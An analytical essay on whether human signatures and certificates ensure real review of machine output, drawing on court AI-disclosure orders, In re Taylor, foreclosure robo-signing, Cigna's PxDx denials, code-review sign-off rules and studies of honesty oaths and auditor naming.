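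Judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (2025) requires every filing to include a certificate about the use or non-use of generative AI "in preparing the filing," but the sample certificates cover only using AI to draft it. A lawyer who writes a brief alone and then asks a chatbot to look for weaknesses in it has used AI to prepare the brief but not to draft it, and may not know which certificate to sign.

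Lawyers can most easily avoid the threat of sanctions by not using the chatbot. Wang's sample certificate for a filing without AI is a single sentence, while the one for a filing with AI names the tool, states that the client was told and consented, and confirms that counsel manually reviewed all cited authority. Asking for the client's consent takes about as long for one paragraph as for a whole brief, so the order may discourage small uses of AI the most. The court loses nothing when the order deters a lawyer who would have filed the chatbot's text unread, but deterring one who would have checked it, or used the tool to find a mistake, makes the filing more expensive or worse.

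Certificates could also discourage candor. Suppose two lawyers each write a first draft of a brief with ChatGPT and then check every sentence, but only one discloses the AI use. That lawyer's opponent searches the brief for errors, the client asks why the bill is not lower, and the judge reads with more suspicion. Nobody finds out about the other lawyer's AI use, because the brief contains no fake citations. A disclosure requirement can therefore penalize careful, honest people, while careless people who hide their AI use are caught only when the AI makes a visible mistake.

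The form of the certificate affects how tempting it is to hide AI use. If only AI users must certify, a lawyer can hide the use by leaving out the certificate. Under Wang's order, everyone who helped draft the filing must sign a statement whether or not they used AI, so hiding AI use in drafting means signing a false statement. Some lawyers who would stay silent would not sign one. The drawback is that every filing needs an extra certificate, including those that involved no AI. Florida's duty to verify all legal authorities applies with or without AI, so it gives nobody a reason to hide AI use.

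The plaintiff in *Hessert* objected that Wang's order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, and intruded on work product, the material a party prepares for a lawsuit and can usually keep from the other side. He also accused the judge of legislating from the bench. On April 17, 2026, Wang rejected these arguments as "without merit."

The passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy contains no further reasons, and Wang was ruling on a challenge to her own order, so the decision is a weak precedent. But the blog's commentary gives a reasonable argument for the result. Courts already require many statements in briefs, such as word counts, confirmation that the other side has received a copy, and the names of those who paid for an outside group's brief. Judges do not generally test such rules against the First Amendment.

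A lawful requirement can still be a deterrent. The plaintiff's work-product objection comes closest to this practical worry, because a party who has to name a tool reveals something about how the case was prepared. But the party reveals little, because the order does not require disclosure of the questions put to the chatbot or its answers.

People without lawyers may have more to lose. A chatbot may be the only help they can afford, and a form that threatens penalties for unverified text could lead them to file something worse or nothing at all. The consequences of a mistake vary widely between courts. Wang may strike a filing that lacks the certificate, but the party can resubmit it, whereas under the Tenth Circuit's rule a litigant can lose the whole appeal.

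The older record of Rule 11 sanctions is a reason for caution. In the five districts the Federal Judicial Center studied, judges started Rule 11 proceedings on their own initiative 67 times. In 34 of those cases, they issued the order without first asking the person to explain, and 19 of the 34 orders were against people without lawyers. The 1993 revision requires judges to ask first. But judges must still decide how much checking is reasonable to expect from someone with no legal training, and a frightened litigant can't know in advance what they will decide.

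The Rule 11 surveys are little help in estimating any of these effects. The researchers questioned lawyers and judges, and the Center's 1990 survey of judges covered only cases in which both sides had lawyers, so they learned nothing about people who would have sued without a lawyer but gave up. We also can't infer from answers about novel legal claims how many lawyers avoid a useful tool, or hide their use of it, because of a certificate.

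An experiment could provide better evidence on candor by having judges rate the reliability of the same accurate brief with and without an AI disclosure. A court could also compare how many papers people without lawyers filed before and after it introduced a certificate, using similar courts without one as a control. If the number fell, someone would still have to find out whether the unfiled papers were groundless, and the people who never filed them would be hard to trace.

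## When have people signed for machine output without reading it?

Surveys record only what lawyers say about their own checking, but in a few cases sworn testimony or leaked company records show what signers did. Most of these signers approved the output of databases and matching software, years before lawyers had chatbots.

### The Taylors' mortgage

Niles and Angela Taylor filed for bankruptcy in September 2007 while in a dispute with HSBC, the bank that held their mortgage. HSBC believed their house was in a flood zone, so it bought flood insurance and charged them about $180 a month. The Taylors kept making their regular mortgage payments but refused to pay for the insurance. HSBC treated each payment as a partial one, so its records showed them falling further behind every month.

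The story of what happened to those records comes from Fuentes (2011), in *In Re Taylor*, a decision of the Third Circuit. (This is the appeals judge Julio Fuentes, not the Illinois magistrate judge who wrote the disclosure order.)

HSBC assigned its foreclosure work through NewTrak, a computer system run by an outside company, LPS. The system chose a law firm and generated the firm's instructions without direct human involvement. In January 2008 it sent the Udren Law Firm the Taylors' name, address, loan number, payment amounts, late fees and past-due sums, but nothing about the insurance dispute.

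Employees of the firm who weren't lawyers used this data to prepare a motion asking the judge to let HSBC resume foreclosure, which bankruptcy normally halts. According to the motion, the Taylors had failed to make their monthly payments since November 1, $4,367 was overdue, and they had little or no equity in the house.

Lorraine Doyle, a managing attorney with 27 years' experience, was responsible for the motion. She compared it with printed screenshots of the NewTrak data but did not open NewTrak herself. The comparison could catch a typing error but could not show whether the Taylors had paid. She had no screenshot to check the statement about equity against. She later admitted that the statement was part of the form and that she knew nothing about the value of the house.

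The Taylors replied in February with copies of six checks, four of which HSBC had already cashed. They also objected to the bank's formal claim for the debt, which a different law firm had prepared from HSBC's database. The claim had the wrong monthly payment, the wrong mortgage note and a house value about $100,000 too low. Doyle answered that all the figures in the claim were accurate, although its monthly payment differed from the one in her own motion.

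At a hearing in May, a junior colleague of Doyle's asked the judge to rule for HSBC because the Taylors had not answered formal questions, and that legally counted as admitting that they had paid nothing. Under questioning, he conceded that HSBC had received a payment. The judge told the firm to get a full payment history. The colleague came back in June without one and explained that he had asked for it repeatedly through NewTrak but could not contact his client directly.

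According to Sather (2009), a bankruptcy law blogger, the judge then spent a year investigating the technology and wrote a 58-page opinion. The amount really in dispute had been $540 at most.

### Why Doyle's check was not a reasonable inquiry

The bankruptcy courts' equivalent of Rule 11 has the same standard of reasonable inquiry. The Third Circuit accepted that lawyers usually may rely on what a client tells them, especially when the client's own records seem to confirm it, because they could hardly work otherwise. But the lawyer must first ask the client for the relevant facts. Doyle had instead let an automated system determine in advance what she would know. If she had asked whether HSBC had any other information about the missed payments, she would presumably have learned of the insurance dispute.

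Doyle also ignored warnings. The NewTrak file contained nothing about equity, the Taylors had sent copies of their checks, and the two sets of figures from HSBC did not match. She also wasn't really relying on HSBC, because she didn't know where NewTrak's data came from and couldn't compare it with the original documents. Fuentes wrote that she had "essentially abdicated her professional judgment to a black box." The rule requires "more than a rubber-stamping of the results of an automated process."

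The Third Circuit did not require bad faith, even though the judge had started the proceedings on her own initiative. A court that does require it in such cases might not have sanctioned Doyle, because nobody found that she knew the motion was false.

The penalties were educational. Doyle had to take courses in professional responsibility and help train the firm's other lawyers. HSBC had to write to every law firm it used in bankruptcies, explaining that they were allowed to contact the bank. A district judge overturned the sanctions, partly because the bankruptcy judge seemed to be sending a message about computerized practice, but the Third Circuit restored them for Doyle and the firm. It cleared Mark Udren, the firm's only partner, because he was involved only as its owner.

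The signature settled who was to blame. HSBC had handed its records to LPS, LPS regarded itself as a conduit, and the lawyers said they had relied on LPS. Fuentes thought they could not all escape responsibility this way, and held the lawyers responsible because they had certified the statements. But the signature had not made the statements any more accurate. The errors came out because the Taylors had kept their checks and the judge kept asking questions.

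### Relying on another lawyer

In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), the Third Circuit had already considered how far a signer may rely on a colleague's inquiry. After a newspaper reported that company insiders had been selling its shares, a lawyer gathered the company's public filings and other material and sued on behalf of a shareholder. Two other lawyers then signed a nearly identical complaint for a different shareholder. They had read the article and the first complaint, and trusted the first lawyer's research.

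The Third Circuit upheld sanctions against the two lawyers because each signer has a personal duty to inquire, regardless of whether the first lawyer's research was good enough. So two complaints with almost the same words could have different legal consequences, depending on what the signers had done before signing.

This is strict, and paying for the same research twice can look wasteful. *Taylor* itself cites *Garr* for the milder point that a lawyer "is not always foreclosed from relying on information from other persons." The strict reading makes more sense if another signature is meant to add another check. A signer who simply trusts the previous one adds only a name, as LoDuca did in *Mata*.

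Mondaq's *Signature Sanctions* describes *Wadsworth*, in which a federal judge in Wyoming fined the lead lawyer $3,000 and two other signers $1,000 each. One of those two had not helped prepare the challenged motion. The judge wrote that "blind reliance on another attorney" can itself violate Rule 11.

### Foreclosure affidavits

Doyle's firm was a small part of a large industry. In many US states a lender must go to court to foreclose, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a statement sworn by someone who claims personal knowledge of the facts or of the lender's records. When foreclosures surged after 2007, the companies that collected mortgage payments had a few employees sign these affidavits in bulk. The practice became known as robo-signing.

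The best evidence comes from the signers' own testimony. Erica Johnson-Seck, who signed for the lender IndyMac and its successor OneWest, testified in a Florida case in July 2009 that she signed about 750 documents a week. She did not read each document before signing and spent no more than 30 seconds on each. She had shortened her signature to save time. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed roughly 10,000 documents a month, which would have left him about one minute for each if he had done nothing else for 21 eight-hour days.

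Stephan's testimony was the most damaging. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a legal aid group in Maine, questioned him under oath in June 2010 while defending Nicolle Bradbury against foreclosure. Stephan's affidavit said he had personal knowledge of the facts, but he admitted that he had not checked the attached documents and did not sign in front of the notary who certified his signature.

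GMAC suspended evictions and foreclosure sales in 23 states that September, and other large lenders soon paused theirs. By then, Johnson-Seck's testimony had been available for more than a year. A courtroom admission became a national scandal only when a defense lawyer had time to spare and the witness came from one of the largest companies. Most homeowners never contested their foreclosures, so nobody questioned the people who had signed the affidavits against them.

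In February 2012, five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of this was relief for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed, and the agreement also covered abuses unrelated to the affidavits. The sum is therefore a poor measure of the harm that unread affidavits did.

The companies argued that the affidavits were a procedural failure and that nearly all the borrowers had stopped paying. That may well be true of most cases, since an unread statement can be correct, just as an unread citation can. But the companies were using the affidavits to prove the debts, and a signature is not proof if the signer hasn't checked the facts. *Taylor* is an example of what such a system can miss, and the court noted that a Louisiana bankruptcy judge had found "sham" affidavits from LPS, the company behind NewTrak.

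### Cigna's batch denials

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described a similar practice in health insurance. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, which covered or administered plans for 18 million people, used software called PxDx to check each billed test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who rejected it in a batch with others by electronic signature.

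Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds.

One Cigna doctor, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a denial letter with her signature for a $350 blood test that had found he was deficient in vitamin D. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor looked at his file and still upheld the denial, because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned that decision seven months after the test.

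Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing small claims had cost more than paying them. Former executives said that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If doctors had read the files and properly reviewed each of those claims, the reviews could have cost more than the denials saved.

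Cigna called the article "biased and incomplete." It said that the system was built to speed up payment for routine tests, denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them, and said that patients had already received the care before the review. It has since given a fuller defense in court, in Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out each side's position. There, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

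This argument has some merit. If the policy pays for a test only with certain diagnosis codes, a computer can compare the codes as well as a doctor can, and ProPublica itself reported Muney's view that the software found claims Cigna had a right to deny. But in that case the doctor's signature was unnecessary, and Cigna should not have told patients that a doctor had made a medical decision. Comparing codes also cannot account for anything unusual in the patient's history.

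### What followed in court

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna read this as allowing software to decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button." The judge held that this reading conflicted with the plans' plain language. He also let some of the patients pursue a claim under a California law that allows only a licensed, competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, on the patients' account, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

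The ruling does not establish that any of this happened, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied even that PxDx is an "algorithm." The judge also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits.

Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, turned out not to have had their claims denied through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer swore that the company sends a particular letter after every PxDx denial and had never sent one to these three, who had no evidence to the contrary. Patients evidently found it hard to tell how Cigna had decided their claims.

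By August 2026 only two plaintiffs remained, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were testifying for both this case and a parallel one in Connecticut. The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027. Until then, the best evidence about the 1.2 seconds is the company records that reporters saw in 2023.

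### Conditions for an empty signature

These cases suggest five conditions that might lead people to sign without checking. *Mata* is a useful comparison because LoDuca also signed without checking.

| Condition | *Taylor* | Foreclosure affidavits | Cigna | *Mata* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More documents than the signer could read | Probably; the firm did high-volume, high-speed work | Yes | Yes | No; one brief |
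| Templates | Yes; a form motion | Yes; standard affidavits | Yes; a list of codes and batch denials | No |
| No access to the underlying records | Largely; contact with HSBC was possible but discouraged | No; signers worked for the companies that kept the records | Unclear; doctors did not see patient files in PxDx reviews | No; LoDuca could have looked up the cases |
| No trace of how much the signer had checked | Yes | Yes | Not inside the company, which had figures on speed | Yes |
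| Pressure from the employer | Yes | Yes; signing in bulk was the job | Yes; monthly scorecards | No sign of any |

The evidence is strongest that people sign without reading when they have too much to review. According to Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, reviewers can properly review everything only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. When the load is greater, they can do only C/(V × L) of the necessary work.

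If properly reviewing a Cigna claim takes five minutes, Dopke would have needed about 10,000 hours for her 121,000 claims. She had at most 320 hours, enough to review about 3 percent of them. If an affidavit takes 15 minutes, Johnson-Seck would have needed 188 hours a week for her 750 affidavits, and a 40-hour week would have covered about a fifth of them.

The formula is close to common sense, and Naito describes it as a hypothesis that nobody has calibrated. But he also cites research from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. This is better evidence than the scandals because it compares what happens before and after a change in the time allowed.

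Volume is only part of the explanation. Johnson-Seck signed 750 documents a week at 30 seconds each, which took her only about six hours. She had other duties, but she could have spent longer on each document.

Naito is mainly concerned with institutions such as patent offices and courts, where outsiders can submit as much as they like. Cigna and the mortgage companies, by contrast, decided how many people to assign to the signing and could have hired more. They had too few people because careful reading was expensive and, for years, signing without it cost them very little.

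Templates are harder to judge. Standard forms can prevent mistakes, and courts and insurers could hardly work without them. But they can also cause mistakes, because they contain statements written before anyone knows the facts. Doyle's false statement about the Taylors' equity came from the form, and the only way to catch it was to notice that no information supported it. A signer who compares the form with the data will look for wrong entries and may never ask where an entry came from.

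Lack of access to records mattered in *Taylor*, where even a conscientious lawyer would have struggled to learn about the insurance dispute through the system. It can't explain every case of signing without reading, because the foreclosure signers worked for the companies that held the records.

The lack of a trace probably does more to explain why the practices lasted than why people stopped reading. Stephan's affidavits looked the same as those of someone who had checked every figure. Cigna used its figures on speed to track output, so they did not make its doctors slow down. The figures became evidence of poor review only when somebody leaked them.

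The employer influenced how signers worked in all three high-volume cases, and this influence connects the other conditions. HSBC discouraged lawyers from calling, GMAC gave one man 10,000 documents a month, and Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared. A signer who insisted on reading would have been disobeying the employer, or at least falling badly behind. Threatening only the signer with a sanction does little to counter this pressure, because the employer controls the workload.

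All of these cases became known because something went wrong. People in other offices with the same volume and templates may check carefully, but nobody writes about those offices. The table therefore can't show how often these conditions lead people to sign without reading.

*Mata* and *Garr* also show that the conditions aren't necessary. Only one of the five applied to LoDuca. He, Doyle and the two lawyers in *Garr* all believed that somebody or something reliable had already done the work. Psychologists call one version of this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

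### Sign-off rules outside the courts

Institutions outside the courts now also require human review of AI output. Their rules differ mostly in what evidence of that review they require.

| Rule | What a person must do | Evidence of the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed professional decides on medical necessity after considering the patient's own circumstances | Regulators may inspect the software; no required record of the time spent on each case |
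| Linux kernel | The person submitting AI-generated code reviews all of it and signs off | The signature, a label naming the tool, and public discussion of the code |
| Google | An engineer other than the author approves a change | A record of the approval and any comments |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Someone reviews the text or has editorial control, and someone takes editorial responsibility | None specified in the article |

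California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to a response to PxDx. It prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A 1.2-second comparison of codes would not meet this requirement.

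But the law that Cigna's patients relied on already allowed only a licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Like many of the AI certificates, SB 1120 therefore mostly restates an existing duty more precisely. It doesn't require the insurer to record which documents the doctor opened or for how long, so a regulator would still have to ask for internal figures like those ProPublica obtained. Many large employers also pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

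Since 2004, anyone who submits code to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has added a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute it. The line covers ownership and licensing but does not certify that the code works. Under the project's guidance on AI assistants, an AI agent may not add the line. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, and an "Assisted-by" line names the tool.

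The submitter offers no proof of having read the code. But as another safeguard, the kernel has a separate "Reviewed-by" line for people who have examined somebody else's code and are satisfied that it is ready. Developers discuss most changes on public mailing lists, so colleagues can see who approved a bad change and may read the code themselves. Van Terheyden, by contrast, had no way to monitor Dopke's work.

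Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. The company's published 2019 guide for reviewers tells them to look at every line assigned to them, but says they may sometimes just scan things like data files and generated code. In 2019 "generated code" meant the predictable output of conventional tools. A reviewer who applied this exception to code from a language model would only scan the code that most needs reading.

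At Google, at least, the workload used to leave time for review. Sadowski and colleagues found in *Modern Code Review* (2018) that a typical Google developer spent two to three hours a week reviewing about four changes. That was before AI wrote much of the code. If developers now produce several times as many changes, V in Naito's formula has grown, but reviewers have no more hours in the day to check them.

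Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated. Under the Act's timetable, this duty applies from August 2, 2026. The publisher need not disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

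Reviewed text therefore needs no label, and a reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text, a person checked it carefully, an editor glanced at it, or the publisher ignored the law. The article does not say how thorough the review must be. A draft code of practice that the European Commission published in December 2025 proposed that publishers who use the exemption record who approved the text. But such a record, like the many that GMAC had, shows only that somebody approved it.

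Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much reviewing people do because of any of these four rules. The nearest figures come from academic publishing, where scientists review each other's papers. Naito cites an estimate that 21 percent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. He also reports that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at two other computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI system had probably made up. Several people had approved each of those papers without anyone removing those references. This doesn't prove that the reviewers failed to read the papers, because reviewers don't usually open every reference.

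## Does signing one's name make a reviewer more careful?

LoDuca in *Mata* and Doyle in *Taylor* both signed without having checked properly. Signing might still make some people more careful. Conference reviewers usually work anonymously, and more of them might open the references if they had to sign their reviews. Two scandals can't show how signers behave on average, so researchers have to compare people who sign with similar people who don't.

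A signed certificate might affect a reviewer in three ways, each of which can happen without the others. Signing a promise may remind the reviewer of it, even if no one reads the form afterward. The reviewer may also become identifiable to outsiders, as an auditor does when a regulator lists her name on a website, whether or not she signs anything. Finally, the reviewer may expect to have to justify her work, as a junior lawyer does when she knows a partner may ask how she checked each citation, even if her name appears nowhere. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately.

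### The claim about signing first

In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top, before they start, than if they sign at the bottom. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023) describes the first of the 2012 paper's three studies. The 101 participants had five minutes to solve 20 math puzzles and earned a dollar for each one they solved. They counted their own correct answers, threw the worksheet away and reported their earnings on a mock tax form, along with what they had spent travelling to the laboratory. Each worksheet had a unique identifier, so the researchers could find out afterwards who had lied.

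The reported effect was large. Of the people who signed at the bottom, 79 percent overstated their score, compared with 37 percent of those who signed at the top. The average exaggeration fell from 3.94 puzzles to 0.77, and the average expense claim from $9.62 to $5.27. A similar pattern appeared in a smaller laboratory study and in data on 13,488 car insurance customers who had to report their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10 percent more miles, which looked like honesty because low mileage can mean a lower premium.

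Governments began redesigning forms. Then Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and Max Bazerman, who was one of the original five, tried five times to use the effect to reduce cheating online and could not reproduce it. They then invited the rest of the original team to help repeat the first experiment with 12 times as many people. The results are in Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*.

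The table shows how signing first affected the amount people reported. The effect is given as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within them. A negative number means less cheating. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Study | Participants | Task | Effect of signing first (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012, laboratory | 101 | Math puzzles | −1.05 |
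| 2012, laboratory | 60 | Math puzzles | −0.53 |
| 2012, insurer | 13,488 | Odometer readings | −0.20 |
| 2020, laboratory | 444 | Dice | 0.11 |
| 2020, laboratory | 408 | Anagrams | −0.01 |
| 2020, online | 442 | Anagrams | 0.05 |
| 2020, online | 743 | Anagrams | −0.05 |
| 2020, online | 2,522 | Anagrams | 0.01 |
| 2020, repeat of the first 2012 study | 1,235 | Math puzzles | −0.04 |

The replication was large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, about a tenth of the original effect. The cheating rate in that experiment also reached 56 percent, which left plenty of room for a reduction.

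The replication team also noticed that, in the insurance data, customers in the sign-at-the-top group had driven about 15,000 fewer miles on average than the others before anyone signed. Random assignment would almost never produce such a difference in groups of that size. In 2021 the blog Data Colada, run by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, published evidence that somebody had fabricated these data, and the journal retracted the paper that year. Two years later Simonsohn and colleagues reported tampering in the first laboratory study as well. Eight rows of its spreadsheet were duplicated or out of order, and those rows showed a very large effect. A hidden file in which Excel records the order of its calculations indicated that somebody had moved several of these rows by hand from one experimental group to another.

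There is no good evidence that it matters where the signature goes. This weakens the case for AI certificates less than it might seem, because the experiments mainly compared people who signed at the top of a form with people who signed at the bottom. The first 2012 study and the 2020 dice experiment also had a group that signed nothing, and neither found a difference between that group and the people who signed at the bottom. Kristal and colleagues thought these two results were too little evidence for any conclusion about signing versus not signing, and the later evidence of tampering weakens the 2012 result further. Kristal and colleagues also mention two field trials that added a signature prompt at the start of a form. The trial in Guatemala did not increase tax collection. The trial in the United States reportedly raised the median sales that vendors declared to the government, but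 it was reported without further statistics.

*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* has a more direct comparison. Future managers played a game in which one player sends another a message and can gain by lying. Some first had the chance to sign an oath to tell the truth. They lied in 41 percent of their messages, compared with 56 percent for the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the expected direction about 7 percent of the time, so this result alone is suggestive at best. Lies that hurt the other player fell by more than half, while lies that benefited both players fell much less.

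### Which promises work

The largest test of honesty oaths used typed or ticked promises instead of signatures. For a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues recruited 21,506 people in the United States and Britain to play a tax game. Players earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income and paid 35 percent of it in tax, which went to the Red Cross. They could underreport without penalty. The researchers tested 21 oaths against a control group that made no promise.

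*Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, published in IESE Insight by the business school of one of the researchers, reports that an oath raised the share of income that people reported by 3.9 percentage points on average. The best of the 21 wordings raised it by 8.5 points. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) reports that the best oath reduced lost tax from 21 percent to 11.6 percent, which left more than half of the loss in place.

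The wording mattered a great deal. In the baseline oath, quoted in Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, players declared that they would "provide honest information in this study." The most effective version named the specific point at which players could lie, "reporting my final income from the sorting task." The second most effective stated explicitly that misreporting was forbidden. Eleven of the 21 oaths had no detectable effect, and most of those appealed to character or community, such as "I am an honest person" and "Honesty fosters trust in society." Zickfeld's team thinks that specific oaths make it harder for people to excuse a lie to themselves.

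Making people type the oath instead of ticking a box made two of the oaths more effective, including the best one. Promises made just before reporting worked slightly better than promises made before the sorting task, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other experiments suggest a smaller benefit. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which pools several studies, reports an effect of only −0.13 on Cohen's scale. If 25 people in 100 would otherwise have lied, an effect of that size would reduce that number to about 21. In one of the studies, the oath increased dishonesty.

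All of these people already knew the truth. They had seen their earnings and only had to decide whether to report them. LoDuca didn't know the truth about the six cases, and honesty alone couldn't have told him without a search. An oath could still help in a case like his, because he did know that he had not opened them. A lawyer who has only checked a filing for grammar can comfortably sign "I have reviewed this filing for accuracy", but would find it much harder to sign "I have opened and read every decision cited". The easiest honest way to sign the second statement is to do the reading. I am extrapolating from the tax game to the law office, and it would be fair to object that nobody in the game had to do any work to keep the promise. Players also made the promise only once, whereas a litigator might sign the same certificate every week for years and stop noticing the words.

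### Auditors who sign and auditors who are named

Company audits offer evidence from real work. An engagement partner is the senior accountant who leads an audit, and in many countries the public long saw only the firm's name. Britain began requiring partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. The United States considered the same rule. Its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, argued in 2009 that "the act of signing itself" would affect partners psychologically, but the big firms objected that personal signatures would expose partners to lawsuits. Under the compromise, in force since January 31, 2017, the partner still signs the firm's name, and the firm reports the partner's name on a separate form within 35 days.

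Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the client's accounts. The most common measure is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet turned into cash, and they depend on managers' estimates. Researchers predict a company's accruals from its business and call the difference between the actual and predicted figures abnormal. A large difference suggests that managers made the results look better than they were and the auditor allowed it.

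Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that abnormal accruals fell in the first year of the British rule. Fewer companies only just reached an earnings threshold. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they state reservations about the accounts, and their fees rose. Carcello and Li generally still found the improvement when they compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

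Chan Li then helped study the American rule in *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019). The study started with a simple comparison of 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure, in the year before the rule and the year after. Accruals and the estimated risk of misstatement fell, but auditors' opinions on internal controls seemed to get worse.

The team then used two control groups to check whether naming the partner had caused these changes. The first was large companies that had already named their partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and published this online, so the rule gave the public little new information. The second was companies whose auditors had signed their reports in the seven months before the rule took effect. Compared with these groups, eight of nine measures of quality showed no significant change, but companies did recognize bad news in their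 earnings sooner. Audit fees rose by about 4 percent relative to the first group, but not relative to the second.

A study can fail to find an effect because it is too small, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large an effect they might have missed. For abnormal accruals, the plausible range was from −0.019 to 0.014, and the British estimate of −0.041 was well outside it.

| Country and rule | Study | Comparison | Result for audit quality |
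| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, signature | Carcello and Li | Before and after; US and European companies | Better |
| Britain, signature | *The facade of accountability* | Four European markets with earlier signature rules | Worse |
| Netherlands, signature | Blay and colleagues | Before and after | No substantial change |
| United States, name on a form | Burke and colleagues | Before and after | Better |
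| United States, name on a form | Cunningham and colleagues | Before and after; two US control groups | Mostly no change |

The other signature studies don't support the conclusion that signing works and naming doesn't. Steven Harris, a member of the American board, expressed much the same view when he accepted the compromise, since he had wanted partners to sign the report themselves. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, examined a Dutch signature rule and, by Cunningham and colleagues' account, found no substantial change. *The facade of accountability* (2025) reports that abnormal accruals rose after the British rule, the opposite of what Carcello and Li had found. It interprets the signature as a ceremony behind which companies went on managing their earnings.

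The choice of comparison probably explains part of the disagreement. In *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) compared audits before and after the American rule and found that they had improved. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar improvement, but it disappeared when they added control groups. Carcello and Li used control groups from other countries, but the British rule took effect during a financial crisis that affected some countries more than others.

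American partners may also have had less room to improve. They already faced inspections, personal penalties and private lawsuits, while Britain did not allow class actions. The firms had argued that a partner with this much at stake would not work harder because of a form. Outsiders may also have taken little notice of the form. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early research found no significant market reaction when the regulator published the names.

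The American result is the better guide to AI certificates in court. A lawyer's name is already on every filing, so the judge and the opponent know whom to blame without a second signature. Signing might have more effect on reviewers whose names outsiders would not otherwise see.

### Expecting to explain oneself

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's decisions to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that its effect depends heavily on the circumstances. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and that cares about accuracy and how they reached their decision. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. If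 they have already committed themselves to a decision, they tend to look for reasons why it was right.

These conditions are hard to meet. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which accountability sometimes led real advertising agency staff to emphasize information that the people they answered to would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

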